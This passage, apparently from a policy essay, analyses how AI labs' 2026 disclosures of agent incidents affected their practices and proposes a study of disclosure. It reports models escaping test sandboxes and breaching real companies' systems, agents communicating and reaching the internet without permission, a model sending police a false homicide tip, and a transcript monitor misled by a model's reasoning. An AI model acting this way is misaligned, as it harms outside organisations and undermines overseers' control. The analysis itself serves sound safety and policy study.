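Other disclosures followed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model on 4 August. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). These confirmations came after Anthropic had publicly encouraged other labs to search their records, but the timing alone doesn't show that Meta or Google searched because Anthropic or OpenAI had published.

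### What outside pressure and outside reviewers added

OpenAI's first account was short. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Five days later, Fortune described a 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-bullet update from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

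OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to share more once its investigation was complete, so we can't simply credit the pressure for that report. The pressure may have led OpenAI to publish sooner or in more detail, and the contrast with Hugging Face's 23 pages must have been uncomfortable.

The full report included facts that reflect badly on OpenAI and that the first announcement had not mentioned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the report, says that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The staff who responded to a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was.

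Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In August, its staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Before METR had read them, the staff noticed that their first search had missed some test runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

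Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept saying that they thought they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. The July account told readers about the incidents quickly, but its explanation was more favorable than the later evidence supported.

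### What the labs changed, and why

Both companies then described changes to their practices. The right-hand column gives another reason each company might have had to make the change.

| Change | Company's stated reason | Another plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI requires monitoring of models' reasoning when its more capable models use tools in training or tests | The Hugging Face incident and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model | Astra might have required it anyway |
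| Anthropic adds a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen | Its own incidents and OpenAI's | Its own incidents might have been enough |
| Anthropic sets isolation and monitoring rules for outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards | The July incidents happened in a partner's environment | Legal and commercial risk from partners' mistakes |
| Anthropic turns off live internet access in internal evaluations | Its monitoring has to catch such behaviour reliably first | Some cases involved government websites |

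These are real changes, and some were expensive. OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also expects staff to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

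However, some of what the labs described in August was not a response to the July disclosures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's earlier work from its response. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Also in April, it began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anyone who simply compared Anthropic's practices in March and September would wrongly attribute this work to the disclosures, which came three months after it began.

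That earlier work had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, so the changes to evaluations are the most likely to have come from the July search.

Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious behaviour, such as models working around restrictions on websites. In one test, a model sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police department's online form.

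Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the condition for restoring access, which is that monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Unlike most rollout plans, this one has a published condition for moving to the next stage. But "reliably" could mean 90% or 99.9%, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

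The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip was dated 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its first search. That search looked only at cybersecurity tests, so it wouldn't have covered this one. Anthropic also says it briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, so it may have expected an official reaction if it did nothing.

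### Whether anyone is safer

There is less evidence on harm. In September, Anthropic tested newer models on a simulated task based on the worst of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model from that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The improvement is large, but disclosure may have contributed little to it. Anthropic found that the underlying biased reasoning had generally been decreasing across its released models, and it suspects that changes in training were responsible. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain whether they would behave the same way on the real internet.

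The new safeguards may matter more than the new models. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. In a similar check, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. OpenAI had these protections before July but hadn't applied them to the tests.

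Counting incidents won't settle whether disclosure makes agents safer, because the count also depends on how much companies search and report. Anthropic knew of none of its four incidents in June and all four by September, although they had all happened before the search began. It now plans to publish reports on model behaviour more often, which will probably increase the number of incidents it reports whether or not its models improve.

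### How far this reaches agent companies

All of these disclosures came from labs or government testers after the event, so they aren't evidence that a startup's launch page would make its product safer.

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers show one way practices could spread. The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to isolate the test, check the isolation beforehand, state what is out of bounds and monitor the run. A tester that refuses could lose access to the models. But the rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so a startup with an invoice agent doesn't have to change anything. A supplier could write similar terms for companies that give its models access to bank accounts.

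Agent startups have changed their products after specific failures became public. Replit did so after a customer posted about a deleted database, and Cursor did so after researchers found a flaw. The customer's post probably affected when Replit made its changes, though losing live data would have been a strong reason to act even if the incident had stayed private. In both cases an outsider reported a specific failure, which is quite different from a vendor describing its own safeguards at launch.

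Nvidia launched a containment platform for agents in September 2026. The timing is consistent with a response to the summer's incidents, but Nvidia had a reason to build the platform anyway, because it can sell it to the growing number of companies running agents.

OpenAI's containment account for dots resembles the one Meta published for Muse three weeks earlier, but this is weak evidence that Meta's disclosure changed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI may have felt that it couldn't publish less than Meta had, but the two companies could easily have written similar documents independently. Both were launching always-on agents with access to mail and money, only weeks after the July incidents, and OpenAI had already published a system card for an earlier agent in 2025. Even if OpenAI did copy Meta's document, it may not have copied Muse's design. Stronger evidence would be a safeguard that Meta described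 on 8 September and that OpenAI's engineers added to dots afterwards.

Some users have also reacted, by restricting or deleting Instinct and Muse, but apparently too few to slow these products much. Muse passed 10 million set-ups within six weeks, despite the published flaw in its Mac app. It might have grown faster without the bad news, and a set-up count includes people who left the next day. The number of users who connect a bank card or their full mailbox would be a better measure of their reaction, because a worried user can keep the agent and give it less access.

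Business customers may respond to disclosures through their lawyers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote an alert about Anthropic's July disclosure for organisations that deploy AI agents, so the information did reach people outside the labs. A change in contracts would be stronger evidence of changed practice than an alert. For example, a bank might refuse to sign until a vendor provided its attack success rate, and the vendor might then change its default settings to lower that rate.

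### What a convincing study would compare

For past cases, companies' code histories and meeting records could show whether engineers had planned a safeguard before a disclosure or started on it afterwards. Anthropic has published some of this information about itself. An outside reviewer with access to several labs could gather it more consistently, and could also examine incidents that a company fixed but never disclosed. If those fixes were as quick and thorough as the ones for disclosed incidents, publicity probably added little.

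The new state laws won't provide a good test of whether disclosure changes practice, because they apply to nearly all large American labs at about the same time, and there are very few such labs.

Agent startups are more promising because there are so many of them. Suppose a model supplier recruited 90 startups that build agents on its model and divided them at random into three groups of 30:

1. Startups in the first group publish their attack success rate and known gaps.
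2. Those in the second prepare the same document but send it only to the supplier.
3. Those in the third do neither until the study ends.

An independent tester would attack every product in its default settings at the start and again after six months. Comparing the group that prepares the disclosure document without publishing it to the group that prepares none would show whether preparation helps by itself. Comparing the group that publishes the document to the group that only prepares it would show what publication adds.

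The study can detect smaller differences if it includes more companies. Suppose the change in attack success over six months varies between companies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 30 companies in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 8 × √(2/30), or about 2.1 points. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.8 points. With three companies in each group, the true difference would have to be more than 18 points for the same chance of detection.

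The tester would need to use new attacks in the second round, because startups could block the old ones. It would also have to record how many tasks each agent completed and how many it handed to a person, since an agent could avoid paying forged invoices by refusing every invoice. The tester would be ethically obliged to tell a startup about any flaw that was exposing its customers' bank accounts. Telling startups in the third group would make their agents safer too, so the study would tend to underestimate the benefit of disclosure.
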